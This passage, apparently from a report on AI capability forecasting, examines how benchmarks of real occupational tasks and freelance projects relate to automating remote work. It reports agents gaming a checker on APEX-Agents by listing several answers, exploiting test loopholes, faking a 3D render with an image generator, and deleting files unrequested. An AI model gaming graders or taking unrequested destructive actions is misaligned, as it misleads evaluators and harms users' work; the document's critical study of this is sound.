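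To make the published and unpublished sets equally difficult, developers can write all the tasks together and choose at random which to publish. They can also estimate any difference in difficulty by testing an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If the older model scores 6 points higher on the published set and the new model scores 10 points higher, contamination probably accounts for about 4 points of the new model's gap, and difficulty accounts for the rest.

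*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize keeps its scored tasks unpublished to limit contamination. Scores on hidden tasks can still overstate ability. Agents can exploit any loopholes the hidden tests share with the public ones, and a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles will do well on both sets.

### What the faults can and cannot explain

Memorization and faulty tests can explain most of the last 16 points on SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold can make a model appear much more capable, and either problem can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. A forecaster who relies on any one public benchmark could therefore be badly wrong about how good AI is or how fast it is improving.

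These faults do little to explain the increase in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The best score on hidden games with the standard scaffold rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, in which case the improvement is less general than it looks, but the models still had to work out games they had not seen.

AI has also succeeded where there was no benchmark to exploit. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody had a proof that could have leaked into the training data, and a computer checked every step. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, another long-standing open problem, although the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Large programs can provide similar evidence. If an AI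 writes a compiler that correctly translates programs people already use, the result doesn't depend on a benchmark's answer key.

Successes like these show that AI's progress is not only an artefact of bad tests. They are less useful for estimating how reliable AI is, because people publicise the problems it solves and seldom count the ones it fails, whereas even a flawed benchmark records the failures.

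## Tests built from the tasks of real occupations

A sound score helps forecast the automation of remote work only if the test resembles what people are paid to do. Most of the benchmarks discussed so far consist of exam questions, puzzles or programming problems. Since 2025, researchers have also built tests from the ordinary tasks of account managers, lawyers, consultants and many other workers.

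### How OpenAI built GDPval

The best known of these tests is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of tasks were digital. People in the chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little under 30% of US wages and salaries.

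Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client from a price list. Each task went through about five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and calculates its scores on those 220, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

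To score a model, another professional from the same occupation reviews the request, the files and two unlabelled products, one by a human expert and one by the AI. The grader picks the better product or declares a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. Graders can sometimes recognize the AI's work by its style (Grok occasionally referred to itself by name), and two human graders agree only 71% of the time.

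The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In the table below, the first figure comes from Patwardhan and colleagues and the second from Fortune (2025). The third is the top score listed in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for Epoch AI. The last two come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5.

| Date | Model | Wins or ties |
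|---|---|---|
| Release, autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it left out GDPval and reported results on tests with more room for improvement. On one of these, AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%.

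More recent GDPval results come from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and check tasks for AI. Mercor does its own scoring, so its figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks and 75.8% on 132 new tasks of the same kind. If we treat each task as passed or failed, this 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the models have learned something about the public tasks or the new ones are harder.

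The best score on the new tasks has risen quickly. It was 65.3% at the start of September, according to an earlier version of Mercor's leaderboard, and 76.4% by late November. The best score on the public tasks rose by only about two points over the same period.

### What parity with experts means

GDPval scores count ties as well as wins, so parity is above 50%. Brand and Burnham report that one version of GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons, tied 21% and lost 29%, for a score of 71%. With the same share of ties, two equally good workers would each win 39.5% and score 60.5%. GPT-5.2 was therefore clearly past parity, and GPT-5.5 is well beyond it.

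This means that when an AI and a professional get the same complete brief, another professional usually finds the AI's product at least as good. The comparison starts after somebody has decided what the client needs, found the right files and written it all down. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the briefs to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find particular data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Nobody has published the same experiment with the models of late 2026. It would be a valuable check on OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at filling such gaps.

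A win rate also counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated most of its products as acceptable but weaker than the human's, or even as better than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for instance by insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. The catastrophic failures were less than 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, but a company might care more about them than about the rest of the score.

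Parity doesn't make work as cheap as the AI's own running costs, either. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the chance that the work is good enough and H the time to do the task by hand. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 0.39. The total comes to 360 minutes, so using the model made the professional only 1.12 times as fast, although the model itself was 90 times as fast. If w rises to 0.85 and nothing else changes, the professional becomes 2.3 times as fast. Even a perfect model would bring only a 3.6-fold gain as long as someone spends 109 minutes on each review. The calculation is a little unfair to AI, because companies also check work by people.

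### APEX-Agents

Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the mess of real work that GDPval lacks. Teams of professionals acted out 33 projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. For five to ten days, they played roles such as partner, analyst and customer, exchanged emails and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. Each project left an average of 166 files, most of them irrelevant to any one task. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete using those files and ordinary office software.

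One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using a share price from one file and earnings from another. Experts who had not seen the tasks before needed an average of 1.37 hours per task on a sample of 96. About 88% of the tasks require only a written message, and the rest require a new or edited file. A second AI model checks the answer against a list of about four requirements, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The checking is fairly reliable because the requirements are facts that are either present or missing. The model's judgments matched those of humans on 98.5% of individual requirements.

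The best score on APEX-Agents at its release in January 2026 was 24.0%, by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February. In July, Mercor found that models were gaining points by giving several answers at once, because the checker only looked for the correct one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised test of 240 tasks in which giving several answers scores no points. The revision also ensures that each task has one right answer, and adds any missing instructions to the project's emails and documents for the agent to find.

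Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with 68.6%. By late November, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. The top score therefore rose about 16 points in under three months. That gain is a better measure of progress than the earlier jump from 30% to 68.6%, because the revised test's clearer tasks raised scores.

The revision also showed that some agents rarely look for context. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, even though the instructions said that useful information might be there. Both did much better when they searched. Developers can probably train agents to search quite easily, which is a reason to expect this weakness to shrink. Agents were also inconsistent. In September, GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, which was the best result.

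High scores on APEX-Agents don't carry over to every test of the same profession. Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is legal work, but only 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks in which graders judge the finished memo or marked-up contract. The gap may simply reflect stricter grading on Harvey LAB.

### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

GDPval and APEX-Agents together cover a few dozen occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, covers nearly the whole US economy, but with much simpler tasks.

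The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which left 62.6% of them. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each of these tasks, about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information, and checked that a model could complete them by writing text. The published results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

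Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. Strict quality checks removed 43% of the original data, leaving 60,845 ratings.

The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. A 7 is "minimally sufficient", meaning the manager could use the answer without edits, but it only just meets the requirements. The table shows how often the models reached each standard and what the researchers project for the best models in 2030.

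| Rating | Standard | All 41 models | Best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 88% to 97% |
| 8 or higher | As good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85% to 96% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker | 27.0% | 78% to 91% |

For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' rate of minimally sufficient answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The projection extends that trend with a fitted model in which the odds of success grow by about 51% a year. Starting from 1.5 to 1 (60%), the odds reach about 2.5 to 1 (71%) after 15 months and about 15 to 1 (94%) by the start of 2030. The projected rate for 2030 is nearer 88% for longer tasks and nearer 97% for shorter ones.

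Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to slow. That label now looks doubtful, since the newest model in their study dates from August 2025 and progress on several other measures has sped up since then. It is probably better to treat 2030 as the date when the old trend would reach that level.

The figures apply only to work that a language model can attempt, so a success rate of 70% doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of a job. Tasks from construction jobs have a higher success rate (68.4%) than tasks from legal jobs (49.8%), presumably because the study includes construction paperwork but not the physical work.

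### Why the gains look gradual

In this study, long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than short ones. Making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%. On METR's software tasks, the same change would lower it to about 34%, based on the slope the MIT researchers calculated from METR's data.

This difference affects how workers would experience automation. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, a better model suddenly succeeds at tasks of a length that its predecessor nearly always failed. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the curve is almost flat, a better model does somewhat better at everything, like a rising tide. In their data, newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of all lengths, and in most kinds of job, which fits the rising tide. Workers and governments would then have several years' warning, but few kinds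 of written work would be safe from automation.

The curve may be flat because much office writing, unlike programming, does not involve long chains of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. The researchers also considered errors in the workers' time estimates, but these would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference.

But the study's design may be partly responsible. Workers said the average task would take them more than ten hours. If GPT-5 can describe such a task in 150 words and a model can answer it in 700, the test probably leaves out much of what made the task long, such as collecting information or consulting colleagues. The researchers point out that the word limit could also have hurt performance on the longest tasks, which would make the curve steeper. The evidence for a rising tide is therefore good for short written answers but weaker for projects that take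 days.

The researchers prefer to track the success rate because time horizons are unreliable when the curve is this flat. The success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which is less dramatic than a time horizon that doubled every 2.7 months.

### Are the tasks too self-contained?

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the test made of freelance projects. They expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rose, but argued that even perfect scores would not show that AI could take over a profession. In each test the agent gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in one result, whereas real clients change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. The tasks also leave out a company's policies and strategy and have been stripped of confidential data, which may make them simpler.

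Brand and Burnham thought that models with high scores would probably change work the way coding agents had changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Epoch AI's newsletter added that models had reached parity on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained small. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 had been out for only two months and companies rarely reorganise that quickly.

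The argument still holds fairly well, though less so on context than on the other points. In the revised APEX-Agents, agents have to find some of their instructions in old emails, and the best ones now pass more than 80% of the tasks. There is no comparable result for tasks where the goals change halfway through or colleagues have to be persuaded. On RedlineBench, which simulates contract negotiations over four turns, the best score on Mercor's page is 49.5%.

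People who see benchmark progress as a sign of coming automation can reply that well-specified tasks are a large part of paid work. Junior analysts and paralegals already work from other people's instructions, and their managers could give the same instructions to an AI agent. The professionals who reviewed GDPval's public tasks rated them 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation. If AI can do such tasks, an employer may need far fewer people even though AI can't do anyone's whole job.

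Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spent their time, and core professional activities took up 47%. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. If AI did all the core work, 53 people could in principle do what 100 do now. The saving would shrink because someone has to write the briefs and check the results, and because some core work doesn't come with a brief. But it could grow if agents also took over routine emails and administration.

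The reply is a good answer to the claim that these tests are irrelevant to employment. But it doesn't show that AI could do the other half of the job, so it isn't enough to support a forecast of full replacement.

### A checklist for comparing a task with a job

Five features are worth checking before treating success on a task as evidence about a job.

| Feature | What to ask | GDPval | APEX-Agents 1.1 | O*NET tasks in the MIT study |
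|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Does the worker have to find out what matters? | Rarely: the brief and files cover nearly everything, apart from web research | Yes, from emails and files | No |
| Changing goals | Do the instructions change during the work? | No | No | No |
| Other people | Does the worker have to ask, persuade or respond to anyone? | No | No: the agent can read old messages, but nobody replies | No |
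| Length | How long does the work take, and do early mistakes spoil later steps? | About 7 hours | About 1 to 2 hours | Typically about 3 hours, with a short written answer |
| Cost of error | Does a disastrous mistake count for more than a small one? | No | No | No |

In bookkeeping, matching one month's payments to invoices resembles these tests on every row of the list, because the records are complete, the goal is fixed, nobody needs persuading, the job takes a few hours, and a mistake is usually easy to correct. Keeping a small company's accounts for a year is different. The owner may forget to mention a loan, or a supplier may dispute a bill. A mistake in January distorts every later month, and missing a tax deadline costs money. Mercor's accounting test, on which Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.5%, is therefore decent evidence about tasks like matching payments but poor evidence about work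 like keeping a company's accounts all year.

The harm an error can do is the easiest feature to overlook, because rare mistakes barely change an average. In the original APEX-Agents runs, agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 attempts, although no task required it. At that rate, an agent that handled 50 tasks a day would delete files about once every 17 days. Current models may well delete files less often, but their pass rates alone wouldn't show it.

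## Tests built from whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI agent can deliver the finished products that freelance clients pay for, such as videos, architectural drawings or working games. It consists of 240 projects, most of which professionals had already completed for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025.

### Where the projects came from

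For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 projects and kept 240 after several rounds of checking. Each project has a written brief, the files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The average time is about four times that for GDPval.

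The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The largest include video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or using the client's live systems. They also left out work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Much of this work would probably be harder for an agent, so leaving it out makes remote work look easier to automate than it is.

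Mazeika and colleagues also excluded most writing projects because AI could already do many of them, and including them would have raised the scores. They dropped most legal work for privacy reasons, and bookkeeping does not appear in their list of categories. Because the RLI mainly tests design and media work, an agent that completes 40% of its projects could be able to do more or less than 40% of remote work.

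### How judges score the work

A judge reads the brief, looks at the professional's product and then examines the AI's. The judge gives the AI's product one of three ratings:

1. It is clearly worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the brief and is better than the professional's.

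Three people judge each product independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3, with no partial credit. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but some products, especially in design, could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

Judges in the original study agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. A better safeguard is that the researchers rechecked every apparent success. They also rechecked a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no successes that the judges had missed, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

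The researchers did not pay a second group of freelancers to redo the projects, so the human score on the RLI is unknown. It may be well below 100%, since even a good freelancer would sometimes deliver work that the judges thought worse than the original.

### An apartment redesign

In one project, a client wants to redesign an apartment. The agent receives a scanned floor plan, photographs and some measurements. It has to trace the plan into a clean digital drawing, propose six furniture layouts and design three versions of the bathroom, each with realistic images and the 3D model used to make them. It also has to draw the lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes for the chosen layout.

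The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three newer AI models delivered. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without textures, so a builder could not have used it. Of the three, Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model, but a client still would not have accepted its work.

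The agents of 2025 often failed in cruder ways. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, advertising images, reports and interactive charts.

### Scores since release

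The table combines results from Mazeika and colleagues, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard and Anthropic. The last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
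| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had succeeded on 35 of those 218. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it succeeded on three of the other 22.

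Counting projects can overstate the value of the work AI completes. The six projects Manus completed successfully were cheaper than average, so they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total price of all the projects.

The jump to 41.3% is by far the largest yet. It came with Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. Anthropic published the score itself and refers readers to a separate technical document for the method. Anyone who plots 41.3% on the same curve as 15.8% should check in that document whether the scaffold, budget and human judging were comparable.

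Part of the jump may be specific to the kind of work in the RLI. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, animation and video, which make up much of the benchmark. On AA-Briefcase, a test of other office work, the new model scored 66.1% and its predecessor 61.5%, a far smaller gain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

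### Better models or better setups?

The testing conditions changed a lot between October 2025 and July 2026. In the first round, agents had a spending limit of $30 per project, and many had to finish within an hour. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The center also switched to the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, and added a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revises the work until the critic accepts it or the budget is spent.

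Raising the spending limit alone would probably have done little. The original agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and none reached $30. They stopped early because they treated their work as finished, and the critic prompted them to continue. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much.

The July results give a rough idea of how much of the rise since release came from the scaffold. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold, and Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher. That gap is more than half of the 13.3-point rise, and most of it must come from the model, since the center set the spending limits so that few projects would reach them. The other 5.8 points, from 2.5% to Opus 4.8's 8.3%, could come from better models, the new setup or both. But 5.8 points isn't a firm upper limit on the scaffold's contribution, because a stronger model may make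 better use of a critic. Running one of the 2025 models in the new setup would show fairly cheaply how much the scaffold contributed.

The July scores are the better guide to what an employer could get from AI. But some of the rise may be a one-time gain from fixing a weak setup, and forecasting from the whole rise means assuming such gains will continue.

### Extending the curve

The scores of 2.5% at release and 15.8% in July 2026 are about eight months apart. A straight line through them rises by 1.66 percentage points a month. A logistic curve is S-shaped, slow at first, fastest at 50% and slow again near 100%. On that curve the log-odds of success rise by a constant amount each month. If m is the number of months after July 2026 and p is the automation rate as a fraction, the two forecasts are

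straight line: p = 0.158 + 0.0166 × m

logistic curve: log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.67 + 0.249 × m

The straight line reaches 50% when m is (0.5 − 0.158) / 0.0166, or about 21 months, in spring 2028. The logistic curve reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens when m is 1.67 / 0.249, or about seven months, in early 2027.

Two scores aren't enough to show which forecast is better. Each formula has two adjustable numbers, so each can fit both scores exactly, which leaves no data to test it. Choosing between them requires a third score or an independent reason to expect a particular shape of curve.

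The scores are also uncertain because 240 projects are a small sample of freelance work. The 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points either way for the score of 15.8% and 6.2 points for 41.3%. The first score rests on only six successes, too few for the usual formula to work well, and a more suitable formula puts it between 1.2% and 5.3%. Varying that score alone within this range puts the logistic date five to eleven months after July and the straight-line date 19 to 26 months after. The choice of curve therefore affects the date more than the sampling error does. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because all the models attempt the same projects.

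Later results were closer to the straight line in September and to the logistic curve in November. For September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the straight line predicts about 20% and the logistic curve about 25%. Astra scored 20.8%. For November, the predictions are 22% and 34%, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. If that score is comparable with the earlier ones, both predictions were too low, the straight line's by much more. However, because of sampling error in the two original scores, the logistic curve's prediction for November could be anywhere from about 21% to 50%.

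If the log-odds keep rising at the old pace from 41.3%, the automation rate will pass 50% around the end of 2026 and reach 90% in about September 2027. A straight line from the first score through the latest reaches 90% in early 2028. Both projections assume that the remaining projects will be as easy to automate as the ones AI has already done. If a group of projects requires a skill that AI lacks, the rate could stay at, say, 70% for a long time.

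Freelancers' employment depends partly on what clients ask for, so a rate of 50% would not mean that half of them had lost their work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that this demand is already shifting.

### Long projects are not harder for AI

Time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder. The Center for AI Safety tested whether this holds for freelance work by grouping the RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals. The models' success rates did not fall on longer projects, and if anything they rose slightly. The center concluded that time horizons don't fit this work and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

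Whether a model can do a project seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. Current models can finish some programming and digital art tasks in minutes when a person would need hours. But they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

Short written answers may explain the similar result in the MIT study, but they can't explain this one, because the RLI requires the whole product. The evidence is still thin. The three models that the center tested in July succeeded on only 15, 20 and 38 projects, and the freelancers reported their own hours, sometimes years later. Longer projects could also be harder within each kind of work, but the center pooled animation, audio and programming, which could have hidden the effect.

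Given this result, people who expect automation soon can't use METR's curve to calculate when AI will handle a month-long design project. Sceptics also can't assume that long projects will stay safe from automation until AI can do all the short ones.

### An AI judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the center built an AI judge that inspects both products in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate for four older agents matched the 3.3% from human judges, then tried it on two newer models.

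| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This partly supports the automation reading, because it suggests that automatic scoring can detect real improvement in work that has no answer key. But the AI judge greatly overestimated the improvement, showing a rise from about 3% to 19% when the human judges saw a rise to 8%.

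The center's explanation is that judging a project requires much the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. The new agents had also revised their work to satisfy an AI critic, which may have made it especially convincing to an AI judge.

This is a problem for the idea that developers can quickly train AI to do anything they can score. Agents trained for design work with a judge like this one could earn high scores by making convincing pictures of rooms that nobody could build.

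## From passing tests to work that people accept

Automatic scoring works best in software, but even there it can pass work that people would reject. Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, expect new code to be correct, follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code, include documentation and tests, and be easy for the next programmer to change.

One task from stdlib, a large open-source library, asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The tests check that the function returns the right piece, even if the text is empty or the requested piece runs past the end of the text. The human author counted the characters with a function already in the library, while an AI agent wrote a new helper function that did much the same thing. If both versions return the right text, they get the same score, but the agent's version leaves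 the maintainers with more code to maintain.

### Tests compared with human reviewers

The emoji task was one of 18 in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an early comparison of automatic and human marking. The tasks came from two mature open-source projects and had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) attempted them without seeing the tests. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none ready to merge into the official version of the program.

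| Fault | 4 attempts that passed the tests | 11 attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as fragile or wordy code | 50% | 64% |

In this very small sample, faults other than errors in the main function were about as common in the attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed.

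METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes to finish an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task. That would still save useful time. But the reviewers made these estimates by comparing the agent's code with the finished human solution, which a developer working on a new problem wouldn't have.

A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), followed in March 2026, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, written by five AI models from mid-2024 to September 2025. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automatic tests.

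Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which patches were human. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' approval rate averaged 24 points below the test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points, so nearly a third of that gap came from strictness or inconsistency that affected human patches too.

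The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, and METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. If the true figure were 55%, the model in the example would score 62% instead of 50%, and if it were 81%, the model would score 42%. The gap also varied a lot between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, so subtracting 24 points from every programming benchmark would be a mistake.

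Some of the rejected patches had faults more serious than bad style. They had passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem, or they broke other code. METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch had to be more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models still scored only about half as well as on the automatic tests.

Time horizons depend heavily on what counts as success. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers would accept the work. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary enough in length for a reliable estimate.

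METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI models. But the study also put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how much finished work the agents of 2025 could deliver unaided, though an agent that gets a round of comments might do much better.

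### Developers who thought they were faster

Even a patch that needs more work might save its author time. METR tested this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. According to np hard's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a summary of the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects where they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they had the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

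Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that they had taken 20% less time.

The slowdown applies only to early-2025 tools and to experts who knew their projects very well. A newcomer might have gained more from the same tools. The lower end of the confidence interval is also close to zero, so the trial is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a large slowdown.

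The developers' mistaken belief matters more today because many estimates of AI's usefulness still come from asking its users. These include the survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of four times. Newer tools are much better, and the staff may well be right that they work faster. But experienced programmers were wrong about whether AI helped them at all, so the exact size of the speed-up the staff reported deserves little trust.

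METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that the results were unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up.

This makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would cut the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. But if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment because doing them by hand would be tedious, the experiment will show no saving. The experiment can also underestimate the saving if the developers most enthusiastic about AI don't take part.

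Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on a single task a misleading measure of productivity. For example, a developer might take 90 minutes to do one task by hand but finish three in two hours by supervising three agents. Each task then takes longer from start to finish, but the developer completes one every 40 minutes on average.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest. This is a change from the slowdown of a year earlier, but METR can't say how large. As an alternative, METR has explored estimating time savings from records of agents at work. METR's *Notes* lists a study of 5,305 such records from its own technical staff, intended to find an upper limit on the savings.

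The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them. People who refuse to work without a tool usually find it valuable, and by early 2026 these developers had months of experience with AI. However, the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

Records of merged code don't depend on what developers believe. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have plausibly made individual researchers there more than twice as productive. People at the company accepted that code for real use, which is a harder test than a hypothetical review. But volume is a rough measure, since an agent may write more code than a person would for the same job, as in the emoji task.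 The count also leaves out how much checking and correcting people did before merging.

### Work without an answer key

Much remote work has no test to pass. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks of this kind that matter for AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

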